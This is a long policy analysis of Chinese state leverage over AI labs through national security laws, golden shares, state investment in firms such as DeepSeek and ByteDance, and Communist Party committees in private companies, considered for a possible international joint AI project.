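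Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote a reply to the Zhong Lun declaration, which he found unconvincing. The article *Huawei* quotes his main objection, that the government can put many kinds of pressure on a company and that these "are not at all limited to criminal prosecution". If so, Huawei might be unable to refuse a backdoor even if Zhong Lun is right that no statute authorises one. The declaration would be little use to an AI lab because it concerned equipment that a manufacturer sells, whereas a lab that runs a chatbot operates a network and owes technical support under Article 30.

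Jeremy Daum, who studies and translates Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreign commentators have read too much into Article 7. He argues that its exact wording matters less than the lack of independent courts to hold the agencies to it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Rule by Law* (2023) supports his point about the courts, finding that Beijing has made its legal system more professional without accepting the principles of the rule of law.

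Carlsson similarly concludes that the Intelligence Law confirmed an existing practice, and that companies find it hard to resist the authorities because of basic power relations and custom rather than any statute. There is some evidence for this. In 2012, five years before the law was passed, a US congressional investigation concluded that Huawei and its rival ZTE appeared to be obliged to cooperate with Beijing.

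The two camps are closer than they look. Even the Cipher Brief article says that repealing the law would be meaningless, because the party holds itself above the law. The camps still disagree about whether Article 7 by itself proves that a company must obey. The sceptics have the stronger argument on that point, but this does not mean a company could safely refuse.

*Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025) suggests why Beijing might write such laws even if it doesn't need them. The article draws on interviews to argue that China's recent laws on exports, sanctions and foreign investment serve partly as signals. The Intelligence Law may have had a similar purpose, though it also alarmed foreign governments.

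### Refusing a demand or challenging it in court

The main limit in the Intelligence Law is the phrase "according to law", which in principle requires an agency to have legal authority for whatever it demands. But the law does not define "intelligence work", and several of its articles refer to "relevant state regulations" that may not be public. Tanner expected that officials might keep the implementing rules for internal circulation, in which case a firm could not check whether a demand complied with them.

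Chinese law places some procedural limits on intelligence and security agencies. Officers must carry documents to use their powers under Article 16 of the Intelligence Law, and the Data Security Law requires strict approval before police or state security agencies obtain data. Article 19 of the Intelligence Law forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 makes them punishable if they do. These rules might help a lab turn away an officer acting alone, but they would help much less against a demand that the agency's leaders had approved.

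Whether refusing to cooperate is an offence depends on which law an agency uses. The Cybersecurity and Data Security Laws expressly penalise refusal. The Intelligence Law penalises only obstruction but, as Tanner points out, does not distinguish it from a mere failure to assist, so a manager who politely declined might still be detained for 15 days. Under the Criminal Law, deliberately obstructing the police or state security agencies on a national security task can bring up to three years in prison if the consequences are serious, even without violence. Refusing to give evidence about another person's spying or terrorism can bring the same sentence in serious cases.

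A company's legal remedies mostly come too late to block a demand. Article 27 of the Intelligence Law lets it report an abuse of power, and the authority that receives the complaint must investigate and reply. Tanner notes that the complaint may have to go to the intelligence agencies themselves, and that the law provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or filing a lawsuit. American companies, by contrast, have challenged intelligence requests and the accompanying secrecy orders in federal court. A Chinese company can seek review of a formal penalty, such as a fine under the Counter-Espionage Law, and then sue, but it would first have to refuse the demand and risk the penalty. Its lawyers could also be punished, under rules issued in 2016, for statements that officials consider a threat to national security.

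There appears to be no public record of a company refusing a demand under the Intelligence Law, or of officials punishing a company under Article 28. This absence is weak evidence either way, because people who disclosed a demand could be detained. The 2012 congressional investigation did not establish that Huawei or ZTE had breached national security.

The clearest documented case of a company handing over information predates every law in the table. In 2004 Beijing's state security bureau asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for data about an email account, and Yahoo supplied it. The account belonged to the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. Yahoo said it had to follow Chinese law.

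Companies also cooperate without being forced, and a company that does so readily may never receive a formal demand. The Jamestown Foundation's report on ByteDance describes a channel for users to report content directly to the internet police, and says that the company's party secretary wanted similar arrangements with most other government agencies.

### Weights, code and staff for a joint project

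For a joint project, the law's scope matters as much as its force. Article 2 lists the purposes of intelligence work, which include protecting state power, sovereignty, people's well-being and sustainable development. Tanner concludes that this could bring virtually any issue within the scope of intelligence work. Article 11 describes the agencies' task more narrowly. As Du and Yu (2020) summarise it in *China Laws Portal*, the agencies collect and process information about acts that endanger China's security or interests and have some foreign involvement, to help the state prevent, stop or punish them.

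Even Article 11 is open to interpretation. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* observes that the targets could be read as only terrorists, spies and dissidents, but that rules issued later in 2017 under the Counter-Espionage Law, which treat some false or distorted statements as a security matter, suggest a wider reading. On either reading, though, intelligence work means gathering information for the government. Training a shared model is not that kind of work, however useful the model might be to China's development.

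If the Ministry of State Security wanted to use a lab's unreleased model to search intercepted documents, it could plausibly describe a copy of the weights as "necessary support" and ask the engineers to help run the model. The NDRC, the planning commission, is not an intelligence agency and has no powers under the law. If it wanted the same weights for an international research centre in Geneva, it would have to persuade the ministry to demand them and to call the transfer intelligence work.

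The nearest thing to a legal basis for giving a lab's model weights to foreigners is Article 13 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets intelligence agencies cooperate with foreign counterparts under state regulations. It might cover a joint project by several countries' security services to track dangerous uses of AI. But Article 19 forbids the agencies to disclose trade secrets, so an agency that had lawfully obtained a lab's weights would still need some other authority to share them.

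Similarly, Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows the internet regulator and other departments to use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. Article 75 provides for disciplining officials who use it for anything else. An inspector who copied a lab's code during a security check could not lawfully pass it on to a joint project.

The Intelligence Law is even less suitable for obtaining computing power. Article 17 covers premises and buildings, which would include a data centre, but it is doubtful whether the AI chips inside count as "communications equipment". Like requisition under the emergency law, the Article 17 power is only temporary.

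An agency could address a demand for staff directly to a researcher, because Articles 7 and 14 apply to individual citizens. It might reasonably require a few days of technical help, but would find it much harder to describe a three-year posting to an international laboratory as necessary support for an intelligence task.

Foreign partners might worry more about what Chinese researchers would have to send home. Carlsson argues that the duty to assist follows Chinese citizens abroad, and that a Chinese parent company can instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate with intelligence agencies. Running a lab's part of a project through a Singapore subsidiary would therefore not put it out of Beijing's reach. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) calls the Chinese government's legal and extra-legal ability to compel companies "unique" and says it includes the power to demand changes to a product. In a joint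 project, the government could use that power to make a company tamper with a shared model.

Australia acted on fears of this kind in 2018, when it effectively barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks, and Sweden did the same in 2020. The Australian government referred to suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". That concern does not depend on any particular statute. Beijing could promise in a treaty not to approach the project's staff, but its partners would struggle to verify that it was keeping the promise, because both the demands and the responses to them are secret.

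The Counter-Espionage Law could also discourage Chinese labs from sharing. Since 2023 its definition of espionage has covered documents, data, materials and items related to national security interests. ODNI notes that the law does not define that phrase. Carlsson expects this to make Chinese companies warier of foreign employees and of outsiders who want to check their work. A joint project would need both groups. A careful lab would want written approval from the security authorities before opening its records to foreign engineers, and none of the cooperation duties provides that approval.

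A demand for assistance would not give the state control over the company. An agency that used all its powers could obtain a copy of a model's weights and an explanation of how they work, but it would have no shares, no vote on the board and no right to appoint managers, set the research budget or sign agreements with foreign partners. It could later demand a copy of a better model only if the company's owners had decided to train one.

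## Special management shares and state funds as shareholders

The state can buy shares in a company to get a vote in how it is run, which the security laws do not provide. State bodies have taken stakes of about 1% in the Chinese units of several internet companies. These stakes, called special management shares or often golden shares, carry far more rights than an ordinary stake of that size. State funds also buy ordinary stakes in start-ups, including AI labs, much as a venture investor would. The company's owners have to agree to either kind of purchase, though they may be under pressure to do so.

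### From state media to private platforms

In November 2013 the party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme that called for trials of special management shares at important state-owned media companies. Many state publishers and broadcasters had become commercial companies and needed outside capital. A special share would let the state sell part of such a company while keeping its say over what the company published. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes a similar use since 2015 at other state-owned enterprises, where the state could give up its majority and stay in control.

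*China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by the data company Sayari, describes the original aim of the 2013 proposal as fairly friendly to business, letting media companies grow with private and foreign money while the government kept some influence. China's media regulator made the idea more concrete in 2016 by advising state groups taking such shares to ask for at least 1% of the company, a seat on the board and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in January 2023.

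The internet regulator, the CAC, extended the system to online news in May 2017. Its rule applies to providers that "meet the conditions" and leaves the details to measures that the CAC was to issue separately. Sayari describes the rule more broadly, as an order to all providers of internet news. Companies need the CAC's licence to carry news, but they cannot tell from the rule whether they must sell a share, to whom or at what price.

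By then, the special share's purpose had changed from preserving some of the state's existing control over state newspapers to buying new control over private internet companies.

### How 1% of a company can carry special rights

A 1% stake ordinarily gives a shareholder very little power, so the special rights have to be granted separately. Under Chinese law, they can be set out in three places.

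The most useful legal instrument is the company's articles of association, or charter. Most Chinese start-ups and operating units are limited liability companies, whose shareholders vote in proportion to the capital they have subscribed unless the articles provide otherwise. The articles can therefore let a 1% holder name a director, or require that director's consent to certain decisions. They bind the company, its shareholders and its managers. If the majority passes a resolution that breaches them, a shareholder can ask a court to revoke it, normally within 60 days.

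Adding such rights to an existing charter requires a two-thirds vote, so a state that buys 1% from a willing minority investor cannot give itself a veto without the agreement of whoever controls the company.

Shareholders can also sign a separate agreement on how they will vote or whom they will appoint. This agreement is easier to keep private than the articles, which the company must file with the registry. However, it binds only those who sign it, and a court may award damages for a breach without undoing the decision, which would be of little use to a regulator who wanted to stop a broadcast.

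The third place to put special rights is in the share itself. Under the revised Company Law, in force since 1 July 2024, a company limited by shares (the form a company needs for a stock-market listing in China) may issue classes of shares with different rights. Article 144 allows classes with higher or lower priority when profits are distributed, with more or fewer votes per share, or with limits on transfer, and it lets the State Council add others. The list doesn't include a share with a veto over content, so the State Council would have to add it, or the company would have to write the veto into its articles. All the special management shares described below predate this provision.

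Outsiders find these arrangements hard to detect because, according to Sayari, Chinese corporate records don't identify golden shares. Its analysts look for clues such as a 1% holding, a state body up the chain of owners, and a new director who used to work for a regulator or state broadcaster.

### ByteDance's state director

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, is the best-documented case because journalists have seen the charter. On 30 April 2021 it sold 1% of its main Chinese unit, Beijing ByteDance Technology, to a company called WangTouZhongWen. According to Bloomberg News' *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021), three state entities own the buyer: the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls; China Media Group, the national broadcaster; and the Beijing city government's investment arm.

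The Irish Times reported that they paid 2 million yuan. That price valued the whole unit at 200 million yuan, while investors valued the ByteDance group at well over $100 billion. The state was plainly paying for the rights rather than a share of the profits.

WangTouZhongWen could name one of the unit's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. The charter gives Wu a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and profit allocation, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay. The other two directors can outvote him on some of these matters.

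Wu's powers over content are much stronger. The unit needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who at a Chinese internet company is in effect the chief censor. Wu can also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and he can call a board meeting at any time. Sayari identifies the editor-in-chief as Zhang Fuping, who was also secretary of the company's party committee.

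The deal did not include ByteDance Ltd., the offshore parent that raises the group's money and operates TikTok outside China. Bloomberg News' source said the company had negotiated for the state to invest in the Beijing unit instead. ByteDance said the unit dealt only with some of its Chinese video and information platforms and held some of the licences they needed. It later renamed the unit Douyin Information Service. Two people briefed on the matter told the Financial Times that the company did this to distance Wu from its global products.

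Sayari cites press reports that the stake was a response to the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business, and that Beijing wanted to secure the app's algorithm. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the stake's terms. Wu had no seat at the company that ran TikTok, and China could keep the algorithm in the country more directly through its controls on technology exports.

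Wu's power over Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, also depends on which subsidiary its researchers and models belong to. If they belong to the Beijing unit, he can vote on the lab's budget and partnerships. Otherwise, the charter gives him no direct power over them.

### Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms

On 4 January 2023, a company under the CAC's fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the purpose was to tighten control over content at Youku, Alibaba's video-streaming service, and UCWeb, its web browser. The subsidiary also gained a director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

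This was a small part of Alibaba, whose entertainment and culture arm accounts for about 4% of group revenue, according to Global Finance. Alibaba develops its Qwen models elsewhere in the group, where a director of Guangzhou Lujiao would have no obvious authority.

Tencent was still negotiating that month over a state stake in one of its main Chinese operating subsidiaries. It wanted the buyer to come from the government of Shenzhen, its home city, but seems not to have succeeded. Sayari reports that in October 2023 a company with ties to the CAC's fund bought golden shares in a subsidiary called Shenzhen Yayue Technology. Executives at the video site Bilibili had similarly hoped for a buyer from Shanghai.

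| Company | Unit in which the state bought a stake | State buyer | Date | Reported rights or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | CAC's fund, China Media Group, Beijing city | April 2021 | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief |
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke | CAC's fund | Before 2023 | A director, vetoes and a say over content |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | A new director; the company denied any veto |
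| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | CAC's fund | January 2023 | A new director; content at Youku and UCWeb |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | Company tied to the CAC's fund | October 2023 | Not public |

All five companies run media platforms, and none of these units is known to develop its group's AI models. It is unclear whether a state body holds such a share in an AI lab, because the registry would not label it and charters rarely become public. The closest case is SenseTime, an AI company that trains its own models. The CAC's fund has a stake in it, but Bloomberg News lists the stake among the fund's ordinary investments and mentions no special rights.

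### Control, censorship or political insurance

Sayari presents special management shares mainly as a means of controlling companies, including their large investments. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, told Global Finance that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's owner, Sina, had allowed the government to appoint a director, veto important company decisions and have a more direct say over content.

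The evidence for control over a company's general business is mixed. Wu votes on mergers and investments, but he has one vote in three, and only in a Chinese subsidiary. Kuaishou told Reuters in November 2022 that its state shareholder had no veto. The rights differ from company to company, so the ByteDance charter is a poor guide to what the state could do at Tencent.

Censorship explains more of the details. In its 2016 guidance, the state asked for content review, the buyers are the internet regulator's fund and state broadcasters, and the strongest powers in the ByteDance charter concern the editor-in-chief. Censorship also explains why the state stayed out of the parent companies, which do not publish anything in China. The CAC may not need a board seat at an AI lab, even though chatbots answer political questions, because it already decides which chatbots may open to the public.

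The third explanation is that a company sells the share hoping that a state shareholder will protect it from other officials. Tencent and Bilibili preferred buyers from their home cities, which fits this explanation because a city government has an interest in the success of its large employers. The Alibaba purchase also came as Beijing was easing a two-year campaign of fines and sanctions against the industry.

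State shareholdings have not reliably protected companies from regulators. The Cyberspace Administration of China's fund owned shares in Full Truck Alliance, a truck-hailing company, but the firm still faced a data security review in 2021. State bodies had also invested in the ride-hailing company Didi and the payments company Ant Group before regulators acted against both. Feng Chucheng, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Bloomberg News that a state-backed investor would not be enough for ByteDance to list, because the obstacle was the amount of data the company held.

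Censorship is therefore the best-supported explanation, at least for the shares whose terms are known. The companies may well have hoped for protection too, but the documents show much more clearly what the state got.

### State money in Chinese start-ups

Ordinary state investment is far larger. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Western funds and wealthy Chinese individuals had pulled back. In July 2026, Xi Jinping urged financial firms to make early, long-term investments in small companies working on "hard technology".

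Chen describes this money as coming from layers of national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds that invest public capital. The national AI industry fund, set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, is the one most directly concerned with AI labs. Almost all its capital comes from the state's third big semiconductor fund.

Local governments invest for their own reasons. In March 2025, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to invest a total of about 1.8 billion yuan in Zhipu. City funds have often required a company to open an office or build something locally in return, though the State Council discouraged this practice in January 2025. A city that invested to gain jobs and tax revenue might not welcome a plan to move a lab's staff to an international research centre.

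Moonshot also has state shareholders. In July 2026, 华夏时报's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* reported that the "national team", a Chinese market term for state-linked investors, had bought in, and that Moonshot was aiming for a valuation above 330 billion yuan. The presence of such investors is weak evidence of state control, because they may answer to different authorities and their shares may carry few votes.

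Kuaishou shows that the two kinds of state shareholding can coexist. The Beijing broadcaster's special share is in Beijing Kuaishou Technology, which belongs to the company's video platform business. Beijing Kling Technology, a separate company for Kuaishou's AI video generator, Kling, signed agreements to bring in the national AI industry fund and a second investor, in a deal that TechNode reported at 1.4 billion yuan in *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). The use of a broadcaster for the platform and an industrial fund for the AI business suggests that the state wanted different things from the two businesses.

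### DeepSeek takes the money and keeps the votes

DeepSeek is the clearest test of how much influence state money buys, because company filings show who owns it. It had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of this, despite earlier speculation that the state's main semiconductor fund would lead the round, as Jiang reported.

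Investors in DeepSeek's funding round had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, instead of buying the company's shares, and could not sell for five years. They got no votes, but did get financial information and a first chance to invest in later rounds. According to *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), which relays a report by the American outlet The Information, the only exception was the national AI industry fund. It invested in DeepSeek directly, was free to sell and could vote.

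So the state's fund received better terms than Tencent, which had invested ten times as much. Its votes were still almost worthless in a contest with the founder. The fund contributed about 980 million yuan, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and the registry gave it about 0.28% of the company, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported. These figures imply a valuation of 350 billion yuan:

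980 million ÷ 350 billion = 0.0028, or 0.28%

Press reports put the valuation at anything from 330 billion to 400 billion yuan, so the implied figure is plausible.

In a second round in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, or about $92 billion, compared with the $74 billion reported in September. State investors supplied about 27% of the new money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which also draws on The Information. Their contribution rose from roughly 1 billion yuan to 28 billion. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities took part.

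The extra 27 billion yuan gave investors almost no voting rights. 郑 reports that the outside investors again entered through a partnership and gave up their voting rights. The national AI fund again bought shares directly, raising its holding to 0.39%. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists all five registered shareholders after the 17 November change.

| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Who controls the votes |
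|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Probably Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round investors' partnership | 17.27% | Liang, through its managing partner |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round investors' partnership | 7.04% | Liang, through the same managing partner |
| National AI industry fund | 0.39% | The fund |

Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, the managing partner of both investor partnerships (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*). In a Chinese limited partnership, the managing partner runs the business however little capital it has contributed. Hangzhou Chengce holds 0.0001% of the second-round partnership.

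Liang's direct holding and the two partnerships give him 49.9% of the votes, so whether he has a majority depends on Ningbo Cheng'en. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his total economic interest at about 67.4% and says that he has kept control. Outside investors own almost all of the two investor partnerships, so nearly 42 percentage points of his interest must come through Ningbo Cheng'en, which means he owns about 84% of that entity. If he also manages it, as seems very likely, he controls 99.6% of the votes, around 250 times as many as the national AI fund.

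China Mobile has the largest gap between economic interest and voting power. It contributed 7.65% of the second-round partnership's capital (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*), which works out at 1.3% of DeepSeek. That stake is more than three times the national AI fund's, but it carries no vote in the company. At the October valuation, state investors together have an economic interest of just under 5%.

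Some investors disliked the arrangement. 杨 reports that one state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Others asked through fund managers for better terms and were told that almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek also vetted its investors and gave them little information. It could do this because more investors wanted to join the round than it had room for.

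The national AI fund has a few rights that the others lack. Any shareholder in a limited liability company may read the minutes of its meetings and ask to inspect its accounts, so the fund could see how much DeepSeek spends on chips, though not its code or model weights. The fund holds far less than the 10% of votes needed to call a special shareholders' meeting, and the reported terms of its investment include neither a board seat nor a veto.

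A stock-market listing could change the balance. DeepSeek has engaged CITIC Securities to prepare for one in Shanghai, and 刘 cites market reports of a prospectus by the end of 2026 and a debut in 2027. DeepSeek would first have to become a company limited by shares. Liang could then seek shares with extra votes, which Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies permits. Because he would need regulators' consent to list, this would also be the natural moment for state officials to propose a special management share, although there is no sign yet that anyone has.

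### What state investors do to companies

Research on state investors helps explain why a strong company would bargain so hard to deny them votes. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu ran an experiment with firms that manage private equity and venture capital in China. The managers rated invented investor profiles, knowing that the researchers would use their answers to match them with real investors. On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Political interference in decisions appeared to be the main reason.

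Other companies gain from having the state as a shareholder. *Special Deals from Special Investors* (Bai, Hsieh, Song and Wang, 2020) uses the registration records of all Chinese firms and finds that the largest private owners tended to have direct investment from state-owned firms. Between 2000 and 2019, private owners with equity ties to the state increased their share of all registered capital by almost 20 percentage points. The paper estimates that this increase may have added considerably to the private sector's output. One possible explanation is that a state partner helps a company past obstacles that local officials would otherwise put in its way.

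The two findings are compatible. A company that struggles to get loans or permits might accept some interference in exchange for help, while one with plenty of willing investors has less reason to. DeepSeek has plenty of willing investors, but it still depends on officials for other things, including permission to list. Neither study looked at 1% stakes with special rights or at AI labs, so they are only a rough guide to how a state shareholder would behave at an AI lab.

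### Using shares to commit a lab to a joint project

To make a lab sign an agreement with foreign partners for a joint project, or contribute model weights, staff or computing power to it, the state would need a majority of the board or the support of whoever controls the company. A state director with ByteDance-style rights could only help to block such an agreement or learn about it early.

At DeepSeek, Beijing could not outvote Liang and would need his agreement to add special rights to the charter. But if officials persuaded him, no outside shareholder could stop him from committing the company to the project, since the only one with a vote is a state fund. He would bear about two thirds of any loss in DeepSeek's value, so he might be hard to persuade unless the project paid for what it received.

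China Mobile owns part of both Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Beijing can appoint and remove China Mobile's senior managers, so in principle Beijing could use it to promote the same policy at both companies. City funds would be harder to coordinate. Managers of state money can also be accused of causing "loss of state assets", a charge that officials use against people who sell public property too cheaply. A fund manager asked to approve a free transfer of a lab's technology to foreigners would probably want written instructions from their superiors.

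Special management shares could become more powerful as Chinese labs move onshore. At ByteDance, the state's director sits on the board of a subsidiary and has no authority over the parent company. DeepSeek has no offshore parent, and Moonshot is dismantling its own. A special share in either lab's main onshore company would apply to the business that employs the researchers and trains the models. That company's charter could give the state consent rights over foreign partnerships or the release of model weights as easily as over the choice of an editor.

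Foreign governments would want to know about any special rights the Chinese state holds as a shareholder in a lab before sharing research with it. As a condition of working together, they could ask for the lab's articles of association and shareholder agreements, and have lawyers check who appoints the directors and whose consent the company needs. This check would reveal special shares more reliably than secret security demands, because rights that a court can enforce against the company have to be written down.

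## Communist Party committees inside private companies

The Communist Party also has its own organisations inside companies, which do not depend on share ownership. A large technology firm usually has a party committee, with branches in departments and regional offices. Most committee members are also managers or employees, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether a decision came from the party or from management.

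### Three members, and a company's duty to make room for them

Article 30 of the party's constitution, which China Daily (2023) published in English, requires a party organisation in any enterprise with three or more full party members. Its form normally depends on the number of members. A branch serves up to about 50 members, and a workplace with more than 100 can have a committee.

The party's constitution binds only its members, so a company's duty to support a party organisation has to come from state law. Institut Montaigne's *Influence without Ownership* traces this duty to the 1993 Company Law, which covered foreign firms in China as well as domestic ones. Article 18 of the current *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for a party organisation in each company, in line with the party's constitution, and obliges the company to supply the "necessary conditions"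 for its activities, mostly space, time and money. The article does not give the organisation a board seat, a vote or a right to be consulted.

The party's constitution gives the party organisation in a private firm the tasks of implementing party policy, seeing that the firm obeys the law, leading the trade union and youth league, and promoting the firm's "healthy development". The party organisation has a larger role in companies that the state owns or controls. Article 170 of the Company Law gives it a leadership role there and has it discuss major business matters, while the party's constitution has it "discuss and decide" them. Beck and Brødsgaard's *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics* found that the party dominates both decisions and appointments in such firms.

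A change of owner could therefore change the committee's legal role. If a state company bought 60% of a lab, Article 170 would apply, giving the committee a legal claim to discuss the lab's strategy. The national AI fund's 0.39% stake in DeepSeek does not have this effect.

### The 2020 opinion on the private sector

In September 2020 the party's General Office issued an opinion on "united front work" in the private economy, meaning the party's efforts to win over people outside its ranks. CSIS's *The Chinese Communist Party Targets the Private Sector* translates it. The opinion instructs party officials to bring entrepreneurs closer to the party, recruit suitable ones as members, and build a core group who are "reliable and useful at critical moments". It also encourages private firms to take part in major national strategies. Where a workplace has no party organisation, the personnel department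 of a county-level or higher party committee may contact business people directly.

Most of the alarm abroad came from one clause, which instructs officials to "guide" private firms towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". Xi Jinping had used almost the same phrase in 2016 about state-owned firms, where it meant building the party's leadership into corporate governance. Around the time the opinion appeared, Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official federation of private business, proposed in a speech that party groups in private companies should control personnel decisions and carry out audits. CSIS concluded that the party intended private firms to follow the state-owned model.

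The opinion is much vaguer than Ye's speech. It does not give a company's party committee power over hiring or audits, and such a provision would not have bound shareholders, because the opinion is a party document, not a statute. When the legislature revised the Company Law three years later, it still limited the committee's leadership role to state-owned and state-controlled companies.

### Who runs a committee and how instructions reach it

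Party members in the company elect the committee for a term of three to five years. The party organisation one level up must approve the secretary, and Article 13 of the party's constitution lets it transfer or appoint the committee's leaders when it considers this necessary. In practice, management has a say too. At NetEase, a games and internet company, senior managers seem to have a strong influence on who stands for election. A secretary whom either the district party or the chief executive strongly disliked would probably not last long.

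The party committee's secretary is often a senior executive. Tencent's has been Guo Kaitian, a senior vice-president. Alibaba gave the post to Shao Xiaofeng, a former Hangzhou police detective who had joined the company's top management. ByteDance's secretary was its editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping. Workers at several internet platforms told the Lowy Institute that their companies now stressed the chief executive's role as head of the party committee.

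Chief executives and board members do not always sit on their company's Party committee. Researchers who visited four private firms in Guangdong in September 2023 found none on the committees of the two large ones.

| | CVTE (electronics) | NetEase (internet) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 6,000 | About 30,000 |
| Party members | About 1,700 (28%) | 1,331 (4%) |
| Branches | 17 | 22 |
| Secretary's company job | Chief strategic resources officer | One of twelve vice-presidents |
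| Other managers on the committee | Heads of personnel, risk control and corporate image | Usually the personnel director and an editor-in-chief |

Both firms give people party jobs that resemble their company jobs. The personnel director handles the party's membership work, and the person responsible for propaganda also looks after publications or the company's image. Among listed private companies, 58.4% have at least one member of the party organisation on the board, supervisory board or management team.

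Most meetings concern the party's own business, such as studying Xi's speeches, admitting members, collecting dues and organising charity work. CVTE's committee also takes an interest in staff welfare and company culture.

Instructions from outside the company usually come from the city or district. In *“Informal Regulation” of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building* (2024), Aifang Ma studied party organisations in China's 100 leading internet firms of 2020 and described two kinds of local party body that promote them, one for private firms and social groups and another for the internet sector. These bodies can approach a company without going through a state regulator, and can influence managerial appointments and content moderation. But their powers are poorly defined, and they cannot routinely organise the activities of a company's party branch.

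Suppose a district's internet-sector committee wants companies to be careful about news during a party congress. Its officials contact a company's party secretary, who raises the matter with the company's committee. The editor-in-chief, who sits on that committee, then assigns staff to the job. Only this last step is an act of the company, and it relies on the editor's authority as a manager. NetEase did something similar during the 2017 and 2022 congresses, when a team guided by its party committee checked news and advertising and made more than 200 suggestions.

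ByteDance shows how closely party work and regulation can be connected. In April 2018 regulators closed its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen party-building and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The closure made the company act, though the party committee gave it a way to show that it had understood.

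The next month the internet regulator's director inaugurated an industry federation, set up partly to promote party organisations in internet firms. China Media Project's *Building the Party's Internet* (2018) reports that Tencent's Pony Ma, Alibaba's Jack Ma and Baidu's Robin Li became vice-presidents. Officials evidently wanted the founders themselves involved. In 2019 Hangzhou assigned 100 city officials to work with 100 local companies, including Alibaba, which suggests that the party committees had not given the city all the access it wanted.

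### How many companies have a party organisation

According to official figures, the share of private firms with a party organisation rose quickly under Xi. It was about 6% in 2003, 21% in 2010 and 73% in 2017. Among the 500 largest private companies, it was 92% by 2020.

The total behind the 73% figure must leave out most private firms, presumably the very small ones. The party counted about 1.88 million private firms with party organisations at the end of 2017, which implies a total of under 2.6 million, but China had more than 27 million private firms at the time. Coverage of all 27 million was about 7%. Firms can also share a branch. Aifang Ma gives the example of one in Dezhou, Shandong, whose six members came from five internet companies. She adds that local officials have seldom punished firms that had three party members but no branch.

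The party had 5.43 million primary-level organisations at the end of 2025, according to Newsgd's *CPC membership tops 101 mln as Party marks 105th anniversary* (2026). This total includes villages, schools and government offices, and the article does not give a separate number for private firms.

Little is publicly known about party organisations at AI start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nearly all of these companies presumably meet the three-member threshold. Even at NetEase's low rate of membership, a lab with 200 employees would have about nine party members, and the rate is probably higher among graduates of China's leading universities. It is unclear whether a branch of that size does much. The leadership can also reach founders without one, as Xi did when he met DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng at a symposium for entrepreneurs in February 2025.

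### What companies wrote into their charters

Company charters are better evidence of the party's role than the share of companies with party committees, because charters show which powers shareholders granted. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) searched the 2015 to 2018 filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for charter amendments about the party. They coded each amendment against ten model provisions that the government had written for state-owned firms.

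State-owned firms were required to take part in the campaign, but about 10% of them had not complied by the end of 2018. Private firms were not required to take part, but 143 of them (almost 6%) did. Private firms with a former official as a director or chief executive were more likely to participate.

The private firms chose mostly harmless clauses:

| Provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
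|---|---|---|
| The company sets up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The company pays for party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The party may nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
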